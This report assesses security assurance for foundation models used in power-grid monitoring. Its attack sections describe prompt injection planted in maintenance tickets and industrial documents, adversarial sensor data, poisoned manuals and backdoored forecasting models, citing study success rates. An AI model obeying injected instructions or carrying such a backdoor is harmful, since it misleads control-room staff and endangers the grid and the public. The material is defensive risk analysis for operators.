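# Security assurance and continuous risk assessment for foundation models in critical infrastructure monitoring

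## What do foundation models do in infrastructure monitoring, and what does assuring them mean?

Infrastructure monitoring is the continuous measurement of power grids, water works, pipelines and similar services, so that people and automatic controls can keep them running and notice trouble early. Computers have done much of this work for decades, and operators, the organisations that own or run the plant, have now begun to add foundation models. These are large models that a developer trains on broad data and that others adapt to many tasks. The best known are the language models behind chatbots. A grid company might use a language model to explain an alarm, or a related model to forecast tomorrow's demand. Assuring a foundation model means using evidence to justify confidence that the system containing it has a stated property in a stated setting, for instance that a wrong answer cannot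 by itself open a circuit breaker.

### From the sensor to the control room

Operational technology (OT) consists of the devices that monitor or control a physical process, as opposed to the information technology (IT) of an office. For example, a sensor on a transformer measures its oil temperature. A controller in the substation collects the reading and can respond by fixed rules, such as starting a cooling fan. The reading then goes to the SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system, which gathers data from many sites, raises an alarm when a value crosses a limit and carries commands back to the equipment. A database called the historian keeps the readings for later analysis. Control room staff watch the screens and decide what to do. According to *Control Room of the Future*, a talk from the US National Laboratory of the Rockies (Choi, 2026), their tasks include forecasting,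 scheduling and dispatching power, asking what would happen if something failed, and restoring service when it does.

Engineers use the Purdue model to sort this equipment into levels, from the physical process up to the company's business networks. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and eight other government agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which uses the model to show where AI is used. This report calls that document the "joint guidance".

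| Purdue level | Equipment | AI uses in the joint guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, actuators | Source of training data for predictive models |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small pretrained models for local anomaly detection or load balancing |
| 2 | SCADA, control-room screens | Predictive models that look for early signs of equipment trouble |
| 3 | Historians, site-wide supervision | Predictive maintenance, recommendations to staff |
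| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and agents for office workflows, joint analysis of OT and IT data |

So predictive models are used mostly at levels 0 to 3 and language models mostly at levels 4 and 5, where they often work on data exported from the OT network. The agencies describe this as typical practice, and some newer tools already don't fit the pattern well.

The separation of levels makes more sense given how much a substation differs from an office. A grid has to run through the night, when an office could restart its mail server, and a burnt-out transformer can't be restored from a backup. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a survey from the Australian science agency CSIRO, lists continuous operation, legacy systems, short testing windows and safety-critical timing as constraints that AI-security research tends to leave out. Much of the older equipment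 also lacks standard data formats, as CISA and its partners point out, so getting clean readings to a model can be hard. An answer that takes ten seconds is fine for maintenance planning but too slow for a protection relay, which has to disconnect a faulty line in a fraction of a second.

Security rules also limit where a model can run. A large transmission company often cannot use a model that only works over the internet. Choi sums up the position of US utilities under the grid's mandatory security standards as "No cloud", but this does not hold for the whole sector. Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025) report in *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, a white paper from Idaho National Laboratory, that many smaller utilities, which face lighter regulation, adopted cloud services quickly.

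### Narrow models and foundation models

Plants have used machine learning for years in a narrow form. Engineers take one plant's records, train a model for one job and let it flag readings that depart from the normal pattern. Forecasters work similarly. The Canadian utility Hydro-Québec did five years of research before it put its own neural networks for load forecasting into production in October 2023, according to Verdict, a trade publication. During a heatwave the following May, one of its older models failed to anticipate that demand would not drop as usual, and staff had to correct the forecast by 1,500 megawatts; the neural network got it right. (One hot day is an anecdote, of course, but five years of preparation is a useful yardstick for what follows.)

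Narrow models can also be consequential. Entergy Louisiana uses one to predict from smart-meter data which distribution transformers are close to failure. Stewart and colleagues repeat a reported total of 536 prevented outages and more than 48,000 avoided outage minutes. Such figures are less certain than they look because they depend on an estimate of what would have happened without the model.

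A foundation model can handle a wider range of inputs and outputs than a conventional anomaly detector. Thapa and colleagues say general-purpose systems differ from narrow AI in their ability to adapt to the material in front of them, combine different sources of information and use external tools. This matters for assurance because engineers who test a conventional detector know what data it learned from and what it can output, whereas a language model can accept and produce any text. A pretrained time-series model is more like the conventional detector because its inputs and outputs are numbers, but it learned from other people's data, which the operator has usually never examined.

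Language-model assistants are the most visible foundation models in control rooms. The National Laboratory of the Rockies, then called NREL, described its 2024 report on eGridGPT as the first research effort to apply language models to control-room decisions. Pilots by grid operators followed. The California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of the state's grid, processes a large volume of requests to take equipment out of service for maintenance, and staff check each one against other records. Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan's *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management* describes a pilot assistant that looks for anomalies in new requests and recommends next steps, but only as advice. It uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches past requests and procedures, then adds the best matches to the model's input so that the answer can cite them. Latitude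 Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* reports that in July 2025 CAISO staff were testing the pilot's four agents one at a time, before any integration.

A second example is aLLarMa, an application from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body that works with utilities. Staff ask about grid alarms in plain English and get a table, a network diagram and a written explanation (EPRI, 2026). In 2026 EPRI added basic suggested actions, which expanded what somebody has to assure more than it changed the software. EPRI keeps the operational data separate from the language model and says its guardrails "eliminate hallucinations", meaning plausible but false output. That is a very strong claim, given that CISA and its partners treat hallucination as a live risk in OT and conclude that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety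 decisions" there. aLLarMa can also handle real-time data on a local server with no internet connection, which brings a language model much closer to level 2 or 3 than the table above suggests. SEA-IT, the Rockies laboratory's alarm tool for SCADA, also runs its model on the premises.

An agent is software that lets a model go beyond answering questions to plan a series of steps and carry them out by calling other programs. EPRI's Raphson uses agents for grid studies. An engineer states an objective, the system drafts a scope of work for approval, and several agents then set up batches of simulations, fix simple modelling problems and write the report. If the job is too long for one session, a new agent starts with the same objective and the latest files. Argonne National Laboratory has built a comparable system, GridMind, as a "reasoning co-pilot" for grid staff that uses proven analysis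 tools for the calculations. Both systems help engineers with studies and analysis, and neither controls live equipment.

Pretrained time-series models, the least conspicuous of these systems, are trained on large collections of measurements from many fields and can then forecast a series they were not trained on ("zero-shot"). Hertel and Nikoltchovska (2026) tested Chronos-2 and TabPFN-TS on forecasting the next day's load for a transmission operator. Without retraining, both were competitive with a model trained on several years of the operator's data. This was an evaluation, not a control-room deployment, and Simeone (2026), in *Time Series Foundation Models for Energy Load Forecasting on Consumer Hardware*, calls it an open question whether such abilities carry over to mission-critical use. *Time Series Foundation Model for Improved Transformer Load Forecasting and Overload Detection*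 is more sceptical about using these models without adaptation, arguing that simple pretraining leaves them unsuited to complex tasks. This and Hertel and Nikoltchovska's result can both be true, because a grid's total load averages over many customers and follows a fairly regular daily curve, while the load on a single transformer is more erratic, and detecting a developing fault is a different task from forecasting.

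In S&P Global's (2026) survey of IT and business staff at utilities and oil and gas companies, 35% of companies described generative AI as "fully integrated" across the organisation, and 27% described agents that way. Three quarters of the utilities were applying some kind of AI to predictive maintenance. But respondents also classed 34% of the past year's AI projects as terminated, compared with 26% across all industries. These figures are self-reported and cover whole companies, including departments such as billing, so they can't be used to estimate how many foundation models process live plant data. Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026) reports a survey on AI for OT cybersecurity, in which 87.7% of respondents were using, testing or planning it and 7.9% had deployed several functions. Security vendors sponsored that survey, and it doesn't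 cover process monitoring. Together, the surveys suggest that interest is nearly universal but deep use in OT is still uncommon.

### A transmission company with two models

A fictional electricity transmission company has 400 large transformers. Sensors on each transformer (level 0) measure oil temperature, load and gases dissolved in the oil. Substation controllers (level 1) send the readings to SCADA (level 2), and the historian (level 3) stores them. Once a minute, a pretrained time-series model at level 3 predicts each transformer's newest reading from its recent history and scores the difference between the predicted and measured values. The score is |*x* − *x̂*| / *σ*, where *x* is the measured value, *x̂* is the prediction and *σ* is the model's estimate of its normal error. A score above a set limit raises an alarm in the control room. Copies of the alarms and readings go to the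 business network (level 4), where a language-model assistant combines them with equipment manuals and maintenance tickets. When staff ask about an alarm, the assistant writes an explanation and, on request, drafts a switching suggestion that lists which circuit breakers to open and close so that power flows around the suspect transformer. A person decides whether to switch and carries out any switching through SCADA. The company bought both products from a vendor, but the underlying models come from separate providers, which release new versions from time to time.

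### Advice, action and risk

Both models in this company are in advisory use, meaning they inform people who then act. In active use, a model's output changes the plant without a person approving each step. CISA and its partners urge caution with active systems because a problem can escalate before staff notice it. Research on switching covers both kinds of use. Researchers have studied deep reinforcement learning, in which a model learns a control policy by trial and error, for tasks that include network switching. Stewart and colleagues warn that such a model could violate grid limits if it is poorly trained. *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid* (2026) describes an advisory language model that proposes which lines to open when a utility cuts power to reduce wildfire risk. Existing grid-analysis tools can check each plan before anyone executes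 it.

Companies differ in how far they want to move towards active use. Khan (2026), chief strategy officer of the US grid operator PJM, writes in *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO* that the company is not talking about autonomous operation of the grid. Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, reports that early adopters in several industries are moving AI into the control loop, and that some are exploring agents for battery, solar and wind farms. Lee runs Dragos, which sells OT security, so he has a commercial interest in the warning. Still, about a quarter of the AI projects in the S&P Global survey were aimed at full autonomy. Stewart and colleagues sensibly suggest basing the degree of automation on the consequences of an error. A customer energy report can be largely automated, whereas autonomous protection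 of the grid may need conventional automation or a manual procedure as a fallback.

Such decisions affect both security and functional safety. Security concerns the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and systems. Functional safety concerns physical harm to people or property when a control system malfunctions. A thief who copies the transmission company's network diagrams breaches security without hurting anyone. If the time-series model loses accuracy as the transformers age and misses one that is overheating, safety is compromised without an attacker. The hard cases involve both, as when an intruder edits a manual and the assistant then drafts a dangerous switching suggestion.

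Risk combines the probability of such an event with the severity of its consequences, most simply by multiplying them. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the company has 1,000 false alarms a year, each costing 50 euros of staff time, and a 1 in 100 chance each year of a missed fault that would cost 5 million euros. Both have an expected cost of 50,000 euros a year. Hardly any engineer would treat them as equal, because the missed fault could also injure someone, so risk assessments usually show probability and consequence side by side.

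The model can also raise many false alarms at an error rate that would look excellent in a test report. It scores each of the 400 transformers once a minute, which makes 576,000 scores a day. If one score in 10,000 raised a false alarm, staff would face about 58 false alarms every day.

### What assurance adds to testing

A test establishes how a model behaved on particular inputs on a particular day. CAISO's practice of testing each agent separately is sound, and assurance needs many such tests. But the operator also wants to know whether the model, data feeds, screens and people together will remain acceptable in its own control room, even in difficult conditions. Benchmark accuracy covers only a small part of the target that Thapa and colleagues describe, which is a workflow that remains bounded, observable, auditable and recoverable even with degraded sensor data, adversarial manipulation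 or emergency time pressure.

With the edited manual, the assistant could pass every test of its language and reasoning and still give the dangerous suggestion, because it followed its source faithfully. Evidence against this failure has to come from outside these tests, by establishing who can change the manuals, whether an independent calculation checks each switching plan, and whether staff have time to reject a plan. An assurance case is a written argument that links such evidence to the claim it supports.

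According to an expert interviewed for *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026), few utilities could establish afterwards "what an AI system read, what it did and why". Language models make this harder because their developers usually build in some randomness, so the same question can get a different answer the next time. Without a log of inputs and outputs, the transmission company could not investigate a bad suggestion, let alone argue that it won't recur.

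Assurance also has to continue during operation, because a new model version, a replaced sensor or a change in how the grid is run can make earlier test results irrelevant. CISA and its partners therefore ask operators to keep validating performance and to set thresholds at which the plant returns to non-AI systems. Continuous risk assessment means re-estimating the risk during operation, both on a schedule and whenever a defined change or warning sign occurs. The transmission company, for example, would decide in advance how many missed or false alarms in a month would lead it to switch off the scoring model and return to fixed temperature limits.

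## How can such a model be attacked or go wrong?

The transmission company can set a threshold only for a failure that somebody there has thought of, so security engineers begin with a threat model, a list of who might attack, what they want and what they can reach. An outsider can send the company a document. Somebody with a stolen password can edit a maintenance ticket, and an intruder in a substation can change readings on their way to SCADA. A supplier's employee, or a thief in the supplier's network, can change the model itself. Both of the company's models are advisory, so an attacker can succeed without reaching a circuit breaker if control-room staff act on a wrong output or do nothing because no alarm came. Some of the failures below can happen without an attacker.

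### Falsified sensor data

In the crudest attack on the time-series model, an intruder who controls the telemetry from an overheating transformer replaces the real temperature with a normal one, so the score stays low and nobody investigates. A subtler attack alters the earlier readings from which the model predicts the newest one, but not the newest reading itself. Suppose the oil is at 95°C, the model predicts 85°C, its normal error *σ* is 2°C and the alarm limit is a score of 4 (all invented numbers). The score is |95 − 85| / 2 = 5, which raises an alarm. If small changes to earlier readings push the prediction up to 88°C, the score falls to 3.5, which does not. The transformer keeps overheating and its insulation deteriorates. Eventually the transformer fails, or a relay disconnects it under heavy load, and its power flows shift onto neighbouring equipment.

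Researchers call inputs altered in this way adversarial examples. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting*, tested them on large forecasting models that they could query but not inspect. They limited the changes to 2% of each dataset's average value and concluded that the models are highly susceptible, but their results on electricity transformers were much milder than that suggests. The average error of TimeGPT, a commercial pretrained time-series model, rose by half on exchange rates but by only 3% on the first of two transformer datasets. On that transformer dataset, error rose by 4% and 5% for two conventional neural networks and by 15% for GPT-4, which forecast by continuing the numbers as text.

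Later attacks did more damage, apparently in part because the researchers allowed themselves larger changes. Ma, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check*, used the same method on forecasts of transformer oil temperature and raised the average error by 28% for TimeGPT, 32% for Google's TimesFM and 43% for TimeLLM, an adapted language model. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, attacked six models with changes as large as the full variance of the input, which is a generous allowance. On transformer data, attackers who could only query TimesFM added 1.7 times its normal error. Attackers who had its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, added 32 times. This is awkward for operators, because published weights let a company run a model on its own premises and also give an attacker a copy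 to practise on. (Not every model was so fragile: UniTS, under the same two attacks, gained 6% and 58%.)

Zhang and colleagues also steered forecasts towards shapes they chose, such as a reversed trend or a slow drift, which is closer to what a saboteur would want than a merely inaccurate forecast. The most recent readings had the most influence. A longer history improved normal accuracy but made attacks more damaging. Going from 128 to 512 readings raised the error under one attack more than sevenfold.

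The laboratory figures probably overstate the danger to a model that scores a live feed every minute, as the company's does. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) points out that earlier attacks compute a separate set of changes for each stretch of input. On a live feed, a reading from noon is part of the input at 12:01, at 12:02 and long afterwards, but the intruder can falsify it only once. In *INTARG*, Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues (2026) came closer to live conditions by giving the attacker limited memory and choosing when to attack as the data arrived. They still raised forecast error by up to 2.42 times while attacking fewer than 10% of time steps.

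Some models have a further weakness because they forecast each measurement separately. *Attack Detection using Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) reports that TimesFM works this way, and proposes it as a second line of defence against attacks that evade a conventional detector. Such a model can miss a falsified oil temperature that is plausible by itself but no longer fits the transformer's load, a mismatch an experienced engineer would probably spot.

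Ma and colleagues built a different detector, which feeds a model several thinned-out versions of the same history and compares the forecasts. The forecasts tend to agree for genuine data and diverge for altered data. With TimesFM on oil temperatures, the detector missed 1.9% of attacks and wrongly flagged 2.9% of clean inputs. Those rates are respectable for a forecast made once a day, but on the company's 576,000 daily scores, the detector would raise about 16,700 false flags a day.

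*Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) looked beyond forecast error toward physical harm by tracing the effect of falsified data on voltages in a simulated local distribution grid with 26 solar installations. The task was to approve or reject requests to feed in more solar power. With accurate telemetry, conventional checking software that included a test for bad data would have rejected 99% of the unsafe requests. Once the attacker controlled the solar telemetry, it approved 95% of them. Local grids have few redundant measurements, so the approval rate should be lower on a transmission grid, where an attacker has to keep more sensors consistent with one another.

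Xia then gave the job to agents built on three Claude models (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus 5.5), which could also read customers' electricity meters that the attacker did not control. Nothing required the agents to check these meters, but they nearly always did, and none of their decisions on 174 unsafe requests caused a voltage violation. So a language model can be the more robust part of a system if it has an independent measurement to consult.

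### Instructions hidden in documents

The company's assistant reads tickets and manuals that many people can edit. Prompt injection means placing text in such material so that a language model treats it as an instruction. For example, an attacker uses a contractor's stolen account to add a sentence to a maintenance ticket. A week later the transformer raises an alarm, and the assistant retrieves the ticket and attributes the alarm to a known sensor fault. Staff leave the transformer in service, and it fails that evening at peak load.

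*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (Watson, Bücheler and Richards, 2026) reports 3,000 such attacks on five models across six kinds of industrial paperwork, of which 65.1% succeeded. The success rate was 57% when the instruction was inside a source document, as in the company's case, and 73.2% when it came at the end of the prompt. In the most relevant task, writing work orders from sensor logs and technicians' notes, attempts to insert false information worked 97% of the time, while attempts to make the model omit something worked 27% of the time.

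The choice of model made an even bigger difference. Overall, attacks succeeded 89.7% of the time against a small Qwen model and 10.7% of the time against a version of Claude Sonnet (the paper gives two different version numbers for it). Even the Sonnet model inserted false information in 45% of the attempts to make it do so. Watson and colleagues suggest that a request to correct a fact looks more like ordinary work than a conspicuous command to ignore earlier instructions does. The three most vulnerable models were small ones with open weights, which a company might run on its own server if its security rules exclude the cloud. Larger and newer open models may well do better. The researchers wrote the documents themselves and counted successes by searching for telltale text, so the 65% figure measures how readily models comply, and a control room would be harder to mislead.

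A model's resistance to a fixed list of attacks does not reliably predict its resistance to a persistent attacker. *IterInject* (2026) used software that rewrote each failed injection and tried again. The first attempts succeeded in only 19 of 992 cases across four models. Rewriting raised the total to 635, with success rates from 35% for GLM-5.1 to 96% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. But the software was told whether each attempt had worked. An attacker who plants a sentence in a maintenance ticket may never see the assistant's reply, unless they have an accomplice inside or a copy of the same product. In *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025), several layers of defence cut the average attack success rate from 73.2% to 8.7%.

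The experiment that most resembles a control room is Lee, Choi and colleagues' *NRT-Bench* (2026), which simulates a nuclear plant with five language-model agents as the shift crew. Attackers could pose as outsiders, colleagues or vendors, or send messages through a compromised helper program, with up to ten messages per attack. An attack counted as successful only if the plant lost one of six critical safety functions, such as adequate cooling. Of 149 attacks, between 8.7% and 12.1% succeeded, depending on which of four models the crew used. The agents operated the plant, though serious actions had to pass a rule-based approval step, so the set-up is closer to active use than the company's assistant is. The experiment replayed recorded attacks, and an attacker who adapted to each model would probably succeed more often.

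Recent models can do better when they have something to check a message against. Xia added a note to the solar task claiming that verification was unnecessary. With that note in place, Haiku fully approved two of 29 unsafe requests, Sonnet approved one and Opus approved none. These rates are far below 65%, but averaging the two results would be a mistake because the rates depend on the model, the attacker's persistence and the independent evidence available. An operator has to measure them under its own conditions.

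### Poisoned sources and backdoored weights

An attacker can also mislead the assistant without planting instructions, as in the earlier case of the edited manual. If the maximum oil temperature in the manual is changed from 105°C to 115°C, the assistant may advise that the transformer can carry more load, and staff may then run it too hot. This attack mainly differs from a doctored ticket in how much it affects. A ticket concerns one job, while a poisoned manual affects every question about that type of transformer, possibly for years. If the vendor maintains the document collection, other customers are affected too. The high success rate of false corrections in Watson and colleagues' tests suggests that this attack could also work, but the corrections they tested still contained a command. A filter for malicious instructions would not detect a wrong number, because it contains no instruction.

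A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone trains into a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The company's acceptance tests would probably miss a backdoor in the time-series model because the test data would not contain the trigger. If an intruder adds the pattern to a transformer's readings months later, the model predicts the temperature rise that a developing fault is about to cause. The prediction then matches the measurement, so no alarm is raised.

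*Mind the Intention* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) traces a backdoor attack from the training data to simulated grid operation. The researchers added altered examples to a forecasting model's training data, choosing false forecasts for the damage they would do to later decisions. They tested the effect on three operating tasks across four standard test grids. In the voltage-control task, the share of voltages outside permitted limits rose from 0.12% with a clean model to 0.80% with the backdoored one. On normal inputs the backdoored model was almost as accurate as the clean one, and two anomaly detectors did no better than chance at finding the poisoned data.

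In one case, a forecast overestimated solar power, which left a battery undercharged. The grid then had to buy electricity at peak prices and interrupt electric vehicle charging. When the researchers removed the option to interrupt charging, the planning software found no workable schedule.

The attacker needs access twice, first to the training data and later to the live readings. Chen and colleagues also used PatchTST, a conventional forecaster, and left out forecasters based on language models, so their percentages don't transfer to a pretrained model. More people handle a foundation model's data and weights before they reach a plant, so more people have a chance to tamper with them. But someone who poisons a small part of a huge general dataset has less control over what happens at one electrical transformer.

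### Updates, leaks and invented answers

A new model version can be better on average but worse for a particular customer. Suppose the provider of the time-series model releases an update that estimates the normal error *σ* at 2.5°C instead of 2°C. A transformer running 9°C above its prediction used to score 4.5 and now scores 3.6. With the limit still at 4, moderate faults like this one are no longer flagged, the same result as in the sensor attack but without malice. If the provider did not announce the update, staff have no reason to look for the missed faults.

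The evidence on updates is indirect. The four models in Lee and colleagues' control room had similar overall failure rates but failed on different attacks, and the same defences helped some models and made others easier to attack. An update could therefore fix some weaknesses and introduce others without changing the model's security score. The company would have to repeat its tests with its own guardrails in place, which it can only do if it knows that the model has changed.

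The assistant works with network diagrams, outage schedules and perhaps relay settings. Leaking these does no immediate harm, but a saboteur who obtains them can wait until one line is out for maintenance and then attack the line that carries its load. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025) made agents pass on information they had seen during a task, with a success rate of about 13% for an attacker who knew neither the user's name nor the model's. That was a general test with personal data, but the mechanism is the same. In the *IterInject* tests, stealing data took fewer attempts than causing direct harm.

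Staff can leak data without an attacker's help, for example by pasting an alarm log into a public chatbot. Thapa and colleagues call this shadow AI, the use of AI tools that the organisation has neither approved nor recorded. They also warn that a language model can memorise operational details from its training data and later reveal them to someone else.

Hallucinations, or invented answers, can occur without an attacker or a corrupted source. If the assistant suggests switching a circuit breaker that doesn't exist, staff will find out as soon as they look for it. It is much more dangerous for the assistant to name a real breaker in the neighbouring bay by mistake. Staff who open it may disconnect a healthy transformer while the faulty one stays in service, and the rest of the substation then has to carry the extra load. An attacker would choose the most harmful error and moment, whereas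 a hallucination is as likely to be trivial as serious. But it can occur in any answer at any time, and it looks just like a correct answer. Performance tests can measure how often hallucinations occur, but how often staff catch them depends on their time, their training and how much they have come to rely on the assistant.

### One model at many operators

Suppose that ten neighbouring transmission companies each face a 1% chance per year of a serious model failure. Between them they expect 0.1 failures a year whether or not they use the same model, but sharing a model can make the failures happen together. The chance that all ten companies have a failure in the same year is negligible if the models fail independently, but 1% if a single fault in a shared model causes every failure.

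Grids cope badly with failures in several networks at once. Engineers plan for the loss of any one large component, and a company in difficulty can usually import power from its neighbours. After a bad update to a shared time-series model, overheating transformers could go unnoticed in several networks during the same heatwave. As they fail, load moves to other transformers that are also too hot, the neighbours have no power to spare, and blackouts spread across the region.

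In Lee and colleagues' results, no attack defeated all four models, and about a third defeated at least one. With a success rate near 10% per model, independent failures would give almost exactly this pattern, since 1 − 0.9⁴ is about 0.34. This suggests that the same attack would rarely succeed against four operators using four different models. However, some of this apparent independence may come from language models varying from run to run, since a model might have resisted some of the attacks that defeated it if they had been tried again.

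Using different models also has disadvantages. A shared model receives more scrutiny than ten separate ones, and a single fix reaches every customer. Different products can also contain the same underlying model or draw on the same document collection, so an operator that buys from a different vendor may gain less independence than it expects.

### Five risk dimensions and the evidence for them

In an incident, these routes would be less separate than a list makes them seem. Thapa and colleagues instead sort the risks by five mechanisms, which can operate at the same time, and classify the sources in their survey the same way.

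| Dimension | Question | Sources | Example at the transmission company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability emergence | What can attackers and defenders newly do with AI? | 157 | An intruder uses a chatbot to write convincing maintenance tickets |
| Infiltration pathways | How does compromise enter through data, models and suppliers? | 65 | The vendor supplies a poisoned manual or backdoored weights |
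| Cross-system propagation | How do failures spread to other systems? | 23 | Neighbouring companies install the same faulty update |
| Control authority | Who or what determines the outcome under stress? | 40 | Staff accept a plausible switching plan because time is short |
| Response capacity | Can the organisation detect, contain and recover? | 35 | Nobody can establish which documents the assistant used |

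Their example is a transmission operator much like the fictional one. A vendor's assistant draws on manuals, incident tickets, notes on the grid's layout and vendor advisories. While the grid is under stress, an adversary compromises one of these sources or a model update, and the assistant recommends an unsafe but plausible switching action. A tired employee with incomplete information accepts it because it appears to follow procedure. The action strains neighbouring systems, while other tools reuse the same wrong information and delay the recovery.

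In this scenario, one altered document became a grid problem as much because of the hurried approval and the reuse of bad data as because of the attack. The conventional labels of prompt injection, data poisoning and supply-chain compromise accurately describe parts of the scenario, but they don't explain how the problem reached the grid. The scenario is an argument about how such failures could combine, and no one has run it from start to finish in an experiment.

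Thapa and colleagues describe the source counts as coverage of the public literature, not frequency of incidents or importance to operators, so the counts don't rank the dangers. They screened 250 records and kept 226. The column adds up to 320 because a source could count under several dimensions. The first dimension also includes defensive uses of AI, so not all of its 157 sources demonstrate attacks.

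Ease of research probably explains much of the imbalance. Researchers can easily test whether a chatbot will write a phishing email, but they can't crash several real grids to study how a failure spreads. Cross-system propagation has the thinnest evidence, with 23 sources, and Thapa and colleagues call its empirical support sparse, yet it could have the largest consequences. An assessor who took the low count as a low probability would make a serious mistake, though there is hardly more evidence that cascades are likely.

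### What has happened in real plants

All the model attacks described above took place in simulations or on stored and synthetic data, but attackers have falsified readings and switched equipment at real facilities without needing a foundation model. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant and came to light in 2010, replayed recorded normal readings so that staff would not notice. In December 2015, intruders remotely opened circuit breakers at Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut off more than 200,000 customers.

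More such attacks are possible. Xia cites a 2025 disclosure of 46 vulnerabilities in solar inverters and cloud platforms from three major vendors, which could have let attackers take over whole fleets of inverters. These vulnerabilities are not themselves attacks, but they make it realistic to assume falsified solar telemetry, as Xia's simulation does.

The attacks on US water systems in 2026 were much simpler, with intruders exploiting weak passwords and devices exposed to the internet. Somebody who can log in to a controller has little reason to craft an adversarial example, so for many utilities better passwords and fewer exposed devices are more urgent than a hardened model. The same kind of access would let an intruder feed false readings to a time-series model, if the plant had one. But the attacks don't show how well an embedded model resists manipulation, because the intruders had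 no need to manipulate one.

A lack of recorded attacks so far would be weak evidence that these models are secure. Attackers have had few such models to target in operational technology (OT), and without logs, a manipulated switching suggestion would probably look like human error.

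## How well do these models perform, and can the tests be trusted?

Even without an attack, the transmission company's time-series model must detect an overheating transformer, and its assistant must explain the alarm correctly. A single company sees too few real faults to test this well, so researchers rely on public recordings. Three of the most widely used come from industrial control systems. SWaT contains 51 signals from a test-bed water treatment plant, recorded over seven days of normal operation and four days of staged attacks. WADI contains 123 signals from a connected water distribution system, and HAI combines boiler, turbine and water-treatment equipment with simulated power generation.

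Studies usually report results on these recordings as precision, recall or F1. Precision is the share of alarms that are real, and recall is the share of abnormal readings that the detector flags. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It ranges from 0 to 1 and is low if either of them is low.

### Pretrained models against conventional detectors

Pretrained time-series models have often lost to much simpler methods on industrial data. In *Exploring Zero-Shot Foundation Models for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection*, Uray, Messineo and colleagues (2026) ran TimesFM on SWaT without retraining it. They fed its internal representation of the signals to a standard outlier detector and got an F1 of 0.480. Random guessing scores 0.218, and measuring how far the readings are from their averages scores 0.782. Principal component analysis (PCA), an old statistical method that learns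 which combinations of readings normally occur together, scores 0.833.

The researchers also compared forecasts with measurements, as the transmission company does, but this method did even worse, with an F1 close to zero. It failed because TimesFM forecast the readings during an attack too accurately. The model's error jumped when an attack began and again when it ended, but fell almost to zero in between, because by then all 100 readings it used for its forecast came from the attack itself. Uray and colleagues conclude that the model is better suited to finding the moment when behaviour changes.

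The same weakness could defeat the company's scoring model. Suppose a failing cooling pump warms a transformer's oil by 0.05°C a minute (an invented figure). After three hours the oil is 9°C hotter than it should be. But a model that has picked up the trend predicts each new reading to within a small fraction of a degree. Its normal error *σ* is 2°C, so the score stays far below the limit of 4. A fixed temperature limit would eventually catch this fault, and a comparison with the load and the weather would probably catch it sooner. Uray and colleagues tested an early version of one model on one plant, so their exact figures won't apply elsewhere. Still, any detector that compares a reading only with the recent past has this problem to some degree.

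*ChronosAD* (Khan, Capogrosso and colleagues, 2026) reports a much better result, an average area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 97% over 11 datasets, including SWaT. This means that a randomly chosen abnormal example outscored a randomly chosen normal one 97% of the time. The method uses the pretrained model Chronos to extract features and trains a further network on them. The result needs careful reading because that network learned from labelled anomalies, while the 11 methods it was compared with came from a literature that mostly works without labels. An operator with few recorded faults would also have to work largely without labels. Khan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and call the study preliminary. It does suggest that the pretrained features contain useful information, since the average AUC fell to 79% without them.

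In *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Pay Off for Industrial Monitoring?*, Wen and Chen (2026) compared pretrained models, without adaptation, with small models fitted to normal data from the same equipment. This is a fairer comparison for a company that has normal data but few examples of faults. Their stricter measure was the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which averages precision over all possible alarm limits. The pretrained model MOMENT did much worse than the small models on simulated jet engines nearing failure and on recordings of faulty pumps. On electricity readings from buildings, TimesFM made the best forecasts but was no better at finding the artificial faults the researchers had inserted.

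Results are more favourable on TSB-AD-U, a benchmark with 350 test series of one signal each. It scores detectors by VUS-PR, a relative of AUPRC that tolerates small timing errors. *LLM-Generated Feature Pools for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (Attia El Hili, Tiomoko and Ancourt, 2026) presents a deliberately simple detector that scored 0.529 using ten statistics, such as the spread of the readings in each stretch of data. Two of the five pretrained models listed in the paper beat it, and the best scored 0.59.

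| Data | Measure | Pretrained model | Conventional method | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT water treatment | F1 | TimesFM, 0.48 | PCA, 0.83 | Uray and colleagues |
| Simulated jet engines | AUPRC | MOMENT, 0.31 | Small neural network, 0.90 | Wen and Chen |
| Pump sounds | AUPRC | MOMENT, 0.59 | One-class SVM, 0.73 | Wen and Chen |
| Building electricity, artificial faults | AUPRC | TimesFM, 0.16 | LightGBM, 0.16 | Wen and Chen |
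| 350 single-signal series | VUS-PR | Time-RCD + MAFT, 0.59 | Ten statistics, 0.53 | Attia El Hili and colleagues |

The choice of pretrained model matters a great deal. On the same 350 series, *LEAP* (Moya-Mota, Aguilera-Martos and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 0.30 for TimesFM and 0.37 for MOMENT, both below a PCA variant at 0.42. The paper's own detector, which trains on the normal part of each series, scored 0.62. A model that forecasts well can evidently be poor at detecting faults, so the forecasting results that attract grid companies to pretrained models are weak evidence that the models will raise reliable alarms.

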